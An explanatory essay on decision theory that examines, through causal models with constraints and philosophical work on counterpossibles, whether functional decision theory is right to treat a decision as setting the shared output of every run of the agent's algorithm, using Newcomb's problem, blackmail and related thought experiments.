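Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* recounts an example by the philosopher David Vander Laan that mixes these suppositions. A student's program searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. If the program printed "Contradiction!", would arithmetic be inconsistent? It would not if the computer had malfunctioned or someone had swapped the code. But we usually take the question to assume that the student's own code ran correctly, in which case arithmetic would have to be inconsistent.

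Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the phrase "the agent's decision algorithm" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean whichever algorithm the agent happens to use, in which case a different output is possible because the agent could have used a different algorithm. If it instead means the particular function that the agent actually uses, a different output is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares intend the second meaning. Their agent considers what would follow if the decision process it actually uses reached another conclusion, rather than if it used another process.

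### Constraints and disconnection

If an ordinary causal model contained F alongside P and A, we could set both runs to "one box" and F to "two boxes", which makes no sense. Total cholesterol has the same problem, because a standard model lets us set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180 instead of 190. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) solves this problem by adding constraints that specify which states are permitted. A solution must satisfy both the equations and the constraints. Some variables may have no equation, so only the constraints limit their values.

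Their simplest example concerns heatstroke. One researcher records the temperature in Celsius (TC) and another in Fahrenheit (TF). The combined model contains:

- an equation, TC = U, where U comes from outside the model
- an equation that makes heatstroke occur if TC is at least 40
- a constraint, TF = 1.8 × TC + 32

TF has no equation. If U is 35, then TC is 35, TF is 95 and there is no heatstroke. If TC is set to 40, TF becomes 104 and heatstroke occurs, as expected.

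If we only set TF to 104, the model has no solution. A hard intervention does not change the other equations, so TC is still 35, and the constraint does not allow 35°C together with 104°F. To get a solution, we also have to *disconnect* TC, which means removing its equation so that only the constraint determines it. TC is then 40, and heatstroke occurs.

Disconnecting a variable is equivalent to trying every value it could take and discarding those that break a constraint. Beckers and colleagues make this an axiom of their logic. If several values remain, the intervention is ambiguous, for example when someone raises total cholesterol and disconnects all of its components.

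What we disconnect can determine how we carry out an intervention. In another of their examples, a point has ordinary coordinates X and Y, a distance R from the origin and an angle θ. The constraints are the geometric relations between these four variables, and each variable also has an equation that keeps it at its previous value. Suppose the point is at (3, 4), so R is 5, and we set X to 6. If we disconnect R and θ, Y stays at 4 and the point moves horizontally to (6, 4). If we disconnect Y and R, the angle stays the same and the point moves outwards to (6, 8). If we disconnect Y and θ, R has to stay at 5, so there is no solution, because a point at distance 5 from the origin can't have an X of 6.

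### Constraining F to equal both runs

We can treat F in the same way. Keep the equations P = f(X) and A = f(X), and the payoff's dependence on P and A. Give F no equation, and add the constraint F = P = A. If f(X) is "one box", interventions have these results:

| Intervention | Disconnected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| F ← two boxes | nothing | no solution, because both runs return "one box" |
| F ← two boxes | A | no solution, because P is still "one box" |
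| F ← two boxes | P and A | both runs return "two boxes", and the payoff is $1,000 |
| A ← two boxes | nothing | no solution, because P is still "one box" |
| A ← two boxes | P | both runs return "two boxes", and the payoff is $1,000 |

Under the axiom, disconnecting P and A means trying all four combinations of their values. When F is set to "two boxes", the constraint leaves only the combination in which both runs return "two boxes". Setting F is therefore the same as overriding both runs, and with more runs we would have to override them all. Overriding the runs removes the equations P = f(X) and A = f(X) but does not change the function f.

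The last two rows of the table are wrong about real machines, because they rule out overriding the agent's machine alone. The constraint in the temperature example holds under every intervention, because nobody can change a room's temperature in Fahrenheit without changing it in Celsius. But P and A are equal only because both machines are working and nobody has interfered with just one of them. Making their equality a constraint assumes that it holds under every intervention, including interventions that would break it by changing only one machine's output.

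A weaker constraint avoids this assumption by defining F as the runs' common output if they agree and as "undefined" if they do not. This constraint holds by definition, whatever anyone does to the machines. Setting A alone to "two boxes" now has a solution, in which F is "undefined" and the payoff is $1,001,000. Setting F to "two boxes" still has no solution until we disconnect both runs. Setting F therefore still means overriding every run, but the runs can now differ. The weaker constraint is the partial map from the earlier derivation, written into the low-level model. Beckers and colleagues suggest a similar construction for abstractions in general, which combines the low-level and high-level models into one model and uses the state map as the constraint.

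In a framework by Blom, Bongers and Mooij, a constraint can apply under some interventions and not others. We could use this framework to keep the constraint F = P = A for joint interventions and drop it for single-run ones. But we would have to specify when to drop it, which is the same choice as deciding which interventions to allow.

### Reasoning from an impossible supposition

In all these models, f(X) stays at "one box". To represent a change in the function itself, we could add a variable V for the value of f at x and let P = V and A = V. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) has a graph like this for two identical programs playing a prisoner's dilemma, with arrows from a single node for the algorithm's output to both players' actions. Setting that node changes both actions, and no arrows need to be cut.

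Nobody can change a function's value, so it is hard to say what such a change would mean. On the standard philosophical accounts, "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in all the most similar possible worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the conditional is true whatever B is. "If f(x) were 'two boxes', the payoff would be $1,000" would be true, but so would the same sentence with $5 instead of $1,000. The same problem arises in a model with constraints when an intervention has no solution, because every statement about what holds in all its solutions is then trivially true.

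Soares and Fallenstein show how this can mislead a procedure that evaluates actions by searching for proofs. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low yield payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the procedure must find the best action for a program that always returns Low. The procedure first searches for a proof that some action leads to a payoff of 3. It can prove that the program does not return Med, so it can also prove "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3". If it checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

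Philosophers disagree about whether all counterpossibles are trivially true. Nobody can construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and straightedge, although the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought he had done so. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger" therefore has an impossible antecedent, but it sounds false. Philosophers who trust this intuition usually add impossible worlds to the standard account, and must then explain which impossible worlds are most similar to ours.

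Timothy Williamson, who defends the standard account, argues that such intuitions do not survive careful reasoning. In an example Kocurek discusses, someone answers "11" to the quiz question "5 + 7 = ?". The sentence "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have given the right answer" sounds false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and by continuing to subtract we find that 0 would be 1. Someone with 0 right answers would then have 1, which would make the sentence true. The usual reply is that we can't rely on all the ordinary laws of arithmetic while supposing that arithmetic is different.

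Mathematicians seem to learn from impossible suppositions. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever stop, but computer scientists still study which other problems would be solvable if one could. Matthias Jenny argues that this makes sense only if some counterpossibles about algorithms are true and others false. *The counterpossibles of science* offers a different explanation, that people can reason from the supposition to its consequences while ignoring that it is impossible, whether or not the resulting conditional is trivially true. Useful reasoning about "if f(x) were different" therefore doesn't prove that there is a fact about what would then happen.

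Another approach changes what the words mean instead of the mathematics. "If Pluto were a planet, dozens of other objects would be planets too" is true if we imagine a broader definition of "planet", and false if we imagine a larger Pluto. Kocurek suggests that we can understand counterpossibles in the first way. We would then imagine that "f" names a function with the value "two boxes" at x. This is consistent, but renaming a function doesn't change what the machines return. They would return "two boxes" only if we also supposed that they run whatever "f" names.

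### Changing a mathematical fact in a causal model

*How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley 2017) is the most detailed attempt to put mathematical facts into structural equations. Its aim is to explain how a mathematical fact can help explain a physical one. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years, and a common explanation is that 13 is prime. A species with a 14-year cycle would regularly meet predators with cycles of 2 or 7 years, while a 13-year cycle avoids this. So if 13 had not been prime, these cicadas would have evolved a different cycle.

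To evaluate this, Baron and colleagues suppose that 13 also has the factors 2 and 6. They replace multiplication with an operation that is identical except that it takes 2 and 6 to 13 instead of 12. They hold fixed the correspondence between numbers and lengths of time in years. Then 13 years divides evenly into 2-year parts or 6-year parts, so predators with those cycles meet the cicadas regularly, and a 13-year cycle loses its advantage.

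Their causal model of the example has 20 propositions, each true or false. Some are about predators and others about numbers. A proposition that depends on others is true only if all of them are. The final proposition is that cicadas evolve cycles of 13 and 17 years. Removing the predator with a 2-year cycle makes it false, and so does setting "13 and 17 share no factors with 2 or 3" to false. The calculation is the same in both cases, and the equations don't depend on whether a proposition is mathematical.

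When we apply this method to Newcomb's problem, there are two correspondences to consider, one between f and the agent's machine and one between f and the predictor's. If we change f(x) to "two boxes" and hold both correspondences fixed, both machines return "two boxes" and the payoff is $1,000. If we hold only the agent's fixed, the predictor's machine still returns "one box" and the payoff is $1,001,000. We therefore get the result needed for the merged model only if we have already decided that both machines would follow the function.

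Baron and colleagues face a similar choice. Numbers correspond to many physical quantities besides the cicadas' life cycles, and if a change in arithmetic changed all of them, galaxies might not form and there would be no cicadas. They therefore hold fixed only the correspondence with the life cycles. They decline to justify this, because they aim to show what a defender of such conditionals must hold fixed, not to prove the conditionals true.

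### Kasirzadeh's objections

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that a change to 13 can't stay as small as intended. Under the new operation, 2 × 6 is 13. Since 6 is 2 × 3, 2 × 2 × 3 is also 13. But 2 × 2 is 4, and 4 × 3 is still 12, so the same product is both 12 and 13.

This derivation assumes that it doesn't matter which two numbers we multiply first. An operation can break that rule without contradiction, so the new one may still be consistent. But if it breaks the rule, it changes much more than the factors of 13. For example, we can no longer speak of the product of 2, 2 and 3 without saying where the brackets go. Baron and colleagues said the new operation would preserve the theorems of ordinary arithmetic, and Kasirzadeh is right that it does not.

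Another objection is that the result depends on how 13 stops being prime. If its only factor were 1, it would not be prime, but the cicadas would keep their 13-year cycle because it would avoid predators at least as well as before. "If 13 were not prime" is therefore ambiguous in much the same way as setting total cholesterol to medium. Baron and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by specifying the factors 2 and 6, but Kasirzadeh suspects that they chose these factors to get the expected answer.

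The output of f seems to avoid this second problem, because "two boxes" is the only alternative to "one box". But an algorithm reaches its output through intermediate steps, which would also have to change. Suppose 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. The schoolbook calculator would show 7337 if 8 + 8 were 17, but then many other sums would be different too. The calculator that counts up never adds 8 and 8. To reach 7337, it would have to skip a number or count one extra time. If we hold every step of both machines fixed, both still show 7336, so they no longer compute the sum.

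We also don't know how far a change would spread within mathematics. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020), in *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, extend their method to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. But Soares and Fallenstein had already noted that we lack a general account of how changing one algorithm's output affects another's. A program that explicitly copies f 80% of the time would clearly be affected. It is much harder to say what would happen to a program that never refers to f but usually gives the same answers.

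Kasirzadeh also argues that such conditionals bring no explanatory benefit. We can test claims about a thrown rock with simulations or similar rocks, but no experiment can make 13 composite. We can, however, override both machines to return "two boxes" and test what happens. That experiment supports the predicted $1,000 payoff, but it tests a joint intervention and gives no evidence about a world in which f(x) is different.

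### Does the function determine the output?

One might also object that an arrow from f(x) to the machines points the wrong way. A machine's circuits and program determine its output on each input, and the function it computes describes those outputs. If the outputs had been different, the machine would have computed a different function, and f would have stayed the same.

The objection is weaker when someone built the machine to compute a particular function. A programmer who wants to square numbers starts with the function and corrects the code until its outputs match. It is then roughly right to say that the output is 49 because 7² is 49, although the physical causes are the programmer's knowledge and the code. Evolution and experience shaped the human brain without a specification of its decision function, and any function that describes its decisions is a summary made afterwards.

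Two working calculators agree even though neither affects the other. Defenders of the arrow can cite this agreement, but it only makes one display evidence about the other. It gives us no reason to think that a change in the function's value would change both displays.

The constraint in the heatstroke model can't determine the direction either, because it is symmetric. We could write the equation for TF instead, as TF = 1.8 × U + 32, and leave TC without one. If we then set TC, the model would have no solution until we disconnected TF. Both versions describe the same weather, but which variable we have to disconnect depends on which one has the equation.

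In the two-run model, we have a physical reason to give equations to P and A but not to F, since each machine computes its own output and nothing computes F separately. This is compatible with the objection, because F can be a useful summary of the two outputs, and we can set F by overriding both machines, even if mathematical functions never determine what machines do.

Someone who accepts the objection can also read "if f had returned something else" as a claim about the programs installed on the machines. Those programs could have been different, but as with the table variable T, we have to stipulate that both machines get the new program.

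Changing the function itself makes this stipulation unnecessary only if every machine that computes f would still compute it when its value was different. All the machines' outputs would then change at once. Kocurek's version of this assumption, *Counterfactual Robustness*, is that the agent is certain it would use the same function even if that function favoured another option. He thinks that humans rarely meet this condition, because they don't know which function describes their decisions, but that it may be reasonable for artificial agents with access to their own source code. For the change to affect both runs in Newcomb's problem, the agent would have to be equally certain that the predictor's machine would still compute f.

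## Whether a decision-maker may treat the shared output as what it controls

An agent that follows functional decision theory makes this assumption about every system that computes its decision function. It asks which output of that function would have the best results, rather than which physical act would. When it considers a different output, it supposes that every other system computing the function returns that output too. In Newcomb's problem, it therefore compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

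Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. If two systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function. Their main illustration is the two distant calculators computing 6288 + 1048. A shared history might explain why two calculators on Earth agree, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the relation would also hold between a human calculator and an alien one on the other side of the universe. A coincidental match is not subjunctive dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

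Under causal decision theory, the agent varies only its own act and whatever that act causes. The two theories use almost the same formula. Let V be the value of the outcome, and let E(V | do(Y = y)) be its expected value after a hard intervention that sets Y to y. In the model of Newcomb's problem with two runs, the agent chooses the output a that maximises:

- E(V | do(A = a)) under causal decision theory
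- E(V | do(F = a)) under functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the difference between causal and functional decision theory to the distinction between types and tokens. The word "noon" contains two tokens of the letter type "o". A causal decision theorist intervenes on a token, the output of one run, while a functional decision theorist intervenes on the type, the output shared by all runs of the algorithm.

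### The argument from abstraction

F can replace P and A in a causal model if every intervention on the runs sets both to the same value. One might hope to derive functional decision theory from this result. The argument would need three premises:

1. F correctly summarises P and A under joint interventions.
2. The correct model of the agent's decision is an intervention on F.
3. An agent should choose the intervention with the best result.

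Setting F to "one box" pays more than setting it to "two boxes", so the agent should take one box.

The merging conditions establish premise 1 for two deterministic machines with the same input. Under both formulas, the agent chooses the intervention with the best expected result, so the two theories share premise 3. They disagree about premise 2. A causal decision theorist can accept that F is a legitimate variable but reply that the agent sets only A.

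Causal abstraction can't settle this disagreement, because its definitions take the list of allowed interventions as given. Joint interventions and overrides of only the agent's machine lead to opposite conclusions about which setting of F has the higher payoff. We therefore have to decide which kind of intervention describes an agent making a decision before we can apply the definitions.

Nor does the success of F show that one run influences the other. In Beckers and Halpern's example of the two lamps, a model in which one lamp copies the other matched a model of independent lamps because the second model allowed only joint settings. The same thing happens with three ways of connecting the machines in Newcomb's problem. If f(x) is "one box", the payoffs are:

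| Connection | No intervention | Both set to "two boxes" | Only A set to "two boxes" | Only P set to "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each machine computes f(x) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 |
| predictor's machine copies the agent's | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| agent's machine copies the predictor's | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The model with F matches the first two columns of payoffs, which are the same for all three connections. The payoffs differ only under interventions on a single run, which that model excludes. The agent's output affects the prediction only in the second case, and in that case a causal decision theorist would take one box too.

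### Deterministic copies

Defenders of premise 2 usually start with exact copies. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) consider a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. They argue that each agent controls its algorithm's output, since it is free to cooperate or defect, and that it also controls its twin's output, since the twin runs the same algorithm. But a critic would say that the agent controls only what its own run returns, so the claim that it controls the algorithm's output already assumes premise 2.

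A better argument is that, for exact copies, an intervention on a single run describes something that won't happen. Vivek Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT*, posted on LessWrong on 13 March 2026, gives an example. Someone runs a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. In each run, the agent can pay $1 to press a green button, and it receives $1,000 if it presses the button in at least two runs.

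The agent gets nothing if no run presses and $997 if all three do. But an agent that varies only one run never presses. If the other two don't press, pressing loses $1, and if they both do, pressing still costs $1 and changes nothing else. Pressing would be decisive only if exactly one of the others pressed, which is impossible for identical deterministic runs.

The example is less damaging to causal decision theory if the runs can randomise independently. A commenter on the post pointed out that an agent considering only its own run can then accept the best joint policy, pressing with a probability of about 99.95%. Each run is decisive 0.1% of the time, so the average value of a press equals its $1 cost. But never pressing is also stable, and the single-run calculation gives no reason to choose the better policy.

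In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, Death perfectly predicts whether a man will stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and waits for him there. The man values survival at $1,000,000. If he is a causal decision theorist and expects to stay, he calculates that fleeing is better, because it changes his location and leaves Death's fixed. If he expects to flee, he calculates that staying is better. One version of the theory ends with a 50.05% chance that he stays. He knows he will die either way, yet he evaluates his options as if he had about an even chance of surviving. He would therefore refuse to pay $1 for a random coin that Death couldn't predict, although using it would give him a real 50% chance.

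This is a serious problem with always modelling a decision as a single-run intervention, but it does not show that the agent intervenes on F. One could also conclude that neither intervention is a good model of deciding, because both replace the equation by which f determines the agent's act, whereas an agent that deliberates normally is running f.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the objection that nobody can control a mathematical function. A deterministic agent can take only one physical act, just as its function can have only one value on a given input. They argue that if considering other values of the function is a delusion, so is considering other acts.

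The comparison is only partly right, since an engineer can override one machine but nobody can change the value of f. Still, an override is not a decision, so the engineer's ability to override a machine doesn't show that the agent overrides one when it decides.

### What the agent can physically change

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, an edited account of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that when causal decision theorists ask what would happen if someone took one box, they imagine that the person's decision function returns "one box". He rejects the idea that they imagine an impossible act, in which the person takes one box while the function still returns "two boxes".

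This works well for a fallible predictor, whose forecast could be wrong, but less well for an exact copy on a working machine. If the agent's output changes and the copy's doesn't, either the machines are running different programs or one of them has malfunctioned.

Schwarz's main objection concerns what is already settled when someone chooses. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin a person who doesn't pay $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and the person will never face such a threat again. Functional decision theory favours refusing, because people who refuse are unlikely to receive threats. Schwarz replies that this person has already received one and cannot choose not to have received it.

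Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in a similar case. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop the release of information that would cost the agent $1,000,000, and makes the threat only after predicting that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The agent should therefore refuse, even with the letter in hand. At error rates above 0.1%, it should pay. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, apparently a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at the printed rate.)

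The $900 is an average over cases with and without a threat. Someone who already has the letter loses $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing. So the dispute is also about premise 3, because "the best result" could mean the best on average before the letter arrives or the best from now on. This difficulty does not arise in the original Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees nothing that depends on its choice, so one could accept F there and still pay the blackmailer.

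The same ambiguity affects claims about which theory makes people richer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory appears to do best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. Schwarz answers that causal decision theorists would not call Newcomb's problem fair in this sense, because the payoff also depends on what is in a box, which the agent can't change. Someone who sees a full box always gains $1,000 by taking both. Functional decision theorists do better over many problems because they see full boxes more often.

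Schwarz allows that an engineer might want to build a purely selfish agent that follows functional decision theory. But the engineer could also build a causal decision theorist who cares about other people or is too proud to pay blackmailers. And an engineer's reasons for choosing an agent's program need not be the agent's reasons for choosing an act, because the engineer can install the program before the predictor examines it, while the agent chooses afterwards.

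Another of Schwarz's cases shows that what functional decision theory recommends can depend on which decisions count as runs of the same function. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "no children", he would probably not exist, so the theory favours having them. A causal decision theorist in his position would have no children and live a better life. A defender of functional decision theory would have to accept this result or explain why the father's decision is not another run of the same function.

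Schwarz also asks why the agent should suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reply that the agent would also have to imagine the predictor forecasting the new function's output. Avoiding the impossible supposition therefore doesn't settle whether to use single-run or joint interventions.

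### A logical version of intervention

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula requires a graph of what would change if the function's output changed. They assume this graph is given, and they say that working out how to construct it is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. Hebbar tries to make progress on this problem by defining a *logical do-operator*, which sets a logical fact, such as what an algorithm returns, and updates what depends on it.

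Hebbar's first example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver rescues a stranded agent only after predicting that the agent will pay on reaching town. Rescue is worth 1,000 and paying costs 1. An agent already in town has observed an effect of the output it is about to set, because being in town depends on what its algorithm returns. This can't happen with ordinary physical causes, whose effects lie in the future.

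The agent could keep the observation or forget it. If the driver occasionally makes mistakes and the agent keeps the observation, not paying is worth 1,000 and paying 999. If it forgets that it is in town, and we ignore the driver's rare mistakes, paying is worth 999 and not paying 0. The agent must also decide whether to cut the arrows into the fact it sets, as a hard intervention does. This gives four options:

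| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | does not pay the driver | pays the driver |
| Leave incoming arrows | does not pay the driver | pays the driver |

An agent that leaves the arrows in the causal graph intact and keeps the facts is following evidential decision theory, which chooses the act that would be the best news.

Forgetting the facts is enough to make the agent pay, so Hebbar uses another case to compare leaving the incoming arrows in place with cutting them. Someone finds a proof that they will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money does not prevent death. If they leave the arrows in place, burning the money is still evidence that they will survive, so they burn it, but if they cut the arrows, they keep it. Hebbar leans towards cutting them but is unsure which option is better, and doubts that anyone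 could find such a proof without a real dependence between the two events.

Setting F to "two boxes" in a structural causal model already recalculates everything downstream of F, so cutting and forgetting is the closest match to this intervention. But the abstraction conditions don't require the agent to disregard a full box it can see.

Treating all runs as one choice also causes trouble with probabilities. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, someone wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. If they bet on tails at each waking, they lose once on heads and win twice on tails, so they should risk up to $2 to win $1. Some philosophers hold that waking also makes tails twice as likely as heads. An agent that accepts this and also credits its choice with both wins counts the second waking twice, once in the probability and once in the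 winnings, and so risks up to $4.

Hebbar's remedy is never to update on observations. An agent would then be allowed to change its beliefs by working out a sum in its head, but not by reading the answer from a calculator. Hebbar calls this distinction arbitrary and ugly, but knows of no better solution.

### Finding the logical graph

To construct the graph, Hebbar starts with an intuitive guess and tests it against *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one gives no further information about the other. For example, whether each of two lamps on one switch is lit is conditionally independent given the switch's position, if the lamps fail independently.

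An agent that is still uncertain about some logical facts can check whether its probabilities fit the proposed graph. But if it already knows that f(x) is "one box", no uncertainty is left to test. Hebbar suggests three ways to proceed:

- Return the agent's model of the world to a state before it knew the answer, though Hebbar has no specific method for this.
- Use a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, and go back to an earlier step.
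- Compare the arguments for two facts, and count the facts as dependent if the shortest argument for both is shorter than the shortest separate arguments combined.

The third method works even when the agent knows all the facts. For example, arguments about what the predictor's machine and the agent's machine return would both include the calculation of f(x), so proving both results together saves work. Hebbar wants to include arguments that are not proofs, since people often become confident of mathematical claims without proof, but has not yet checked whether the resulting graphs match intuitions about logical causes.

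Hebbar acknowledges that even perfect knowledge of the independences may not determine the direction of the arrows. Suppose each machine occasionally makes an error, and P and A are independent given F. This fits both a graph in which F affects both outputs (P ← F → A) and a chain (A → F → P). Setting F changes both outputs in the first graph, but only the predictor's output in the second. An agent that knew only these independences could not tell whether setting F was a joint intervention.

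Hebbar expects real graphs to contain enough other variables to rule out the wrong arrows. Suppose cosmic rays sometimes force the agent's machine to return "two boxes". The predictor's machine would return "two boxes" more often in those cases if the chain were correct, but not if the first graph were correct. Records of such faults could therefore be evidence against the chain. But they would fit equally well if the middle variable were a program file that both machines had downloaded, so they would not show that the middle variable is the value of a mathematical function.
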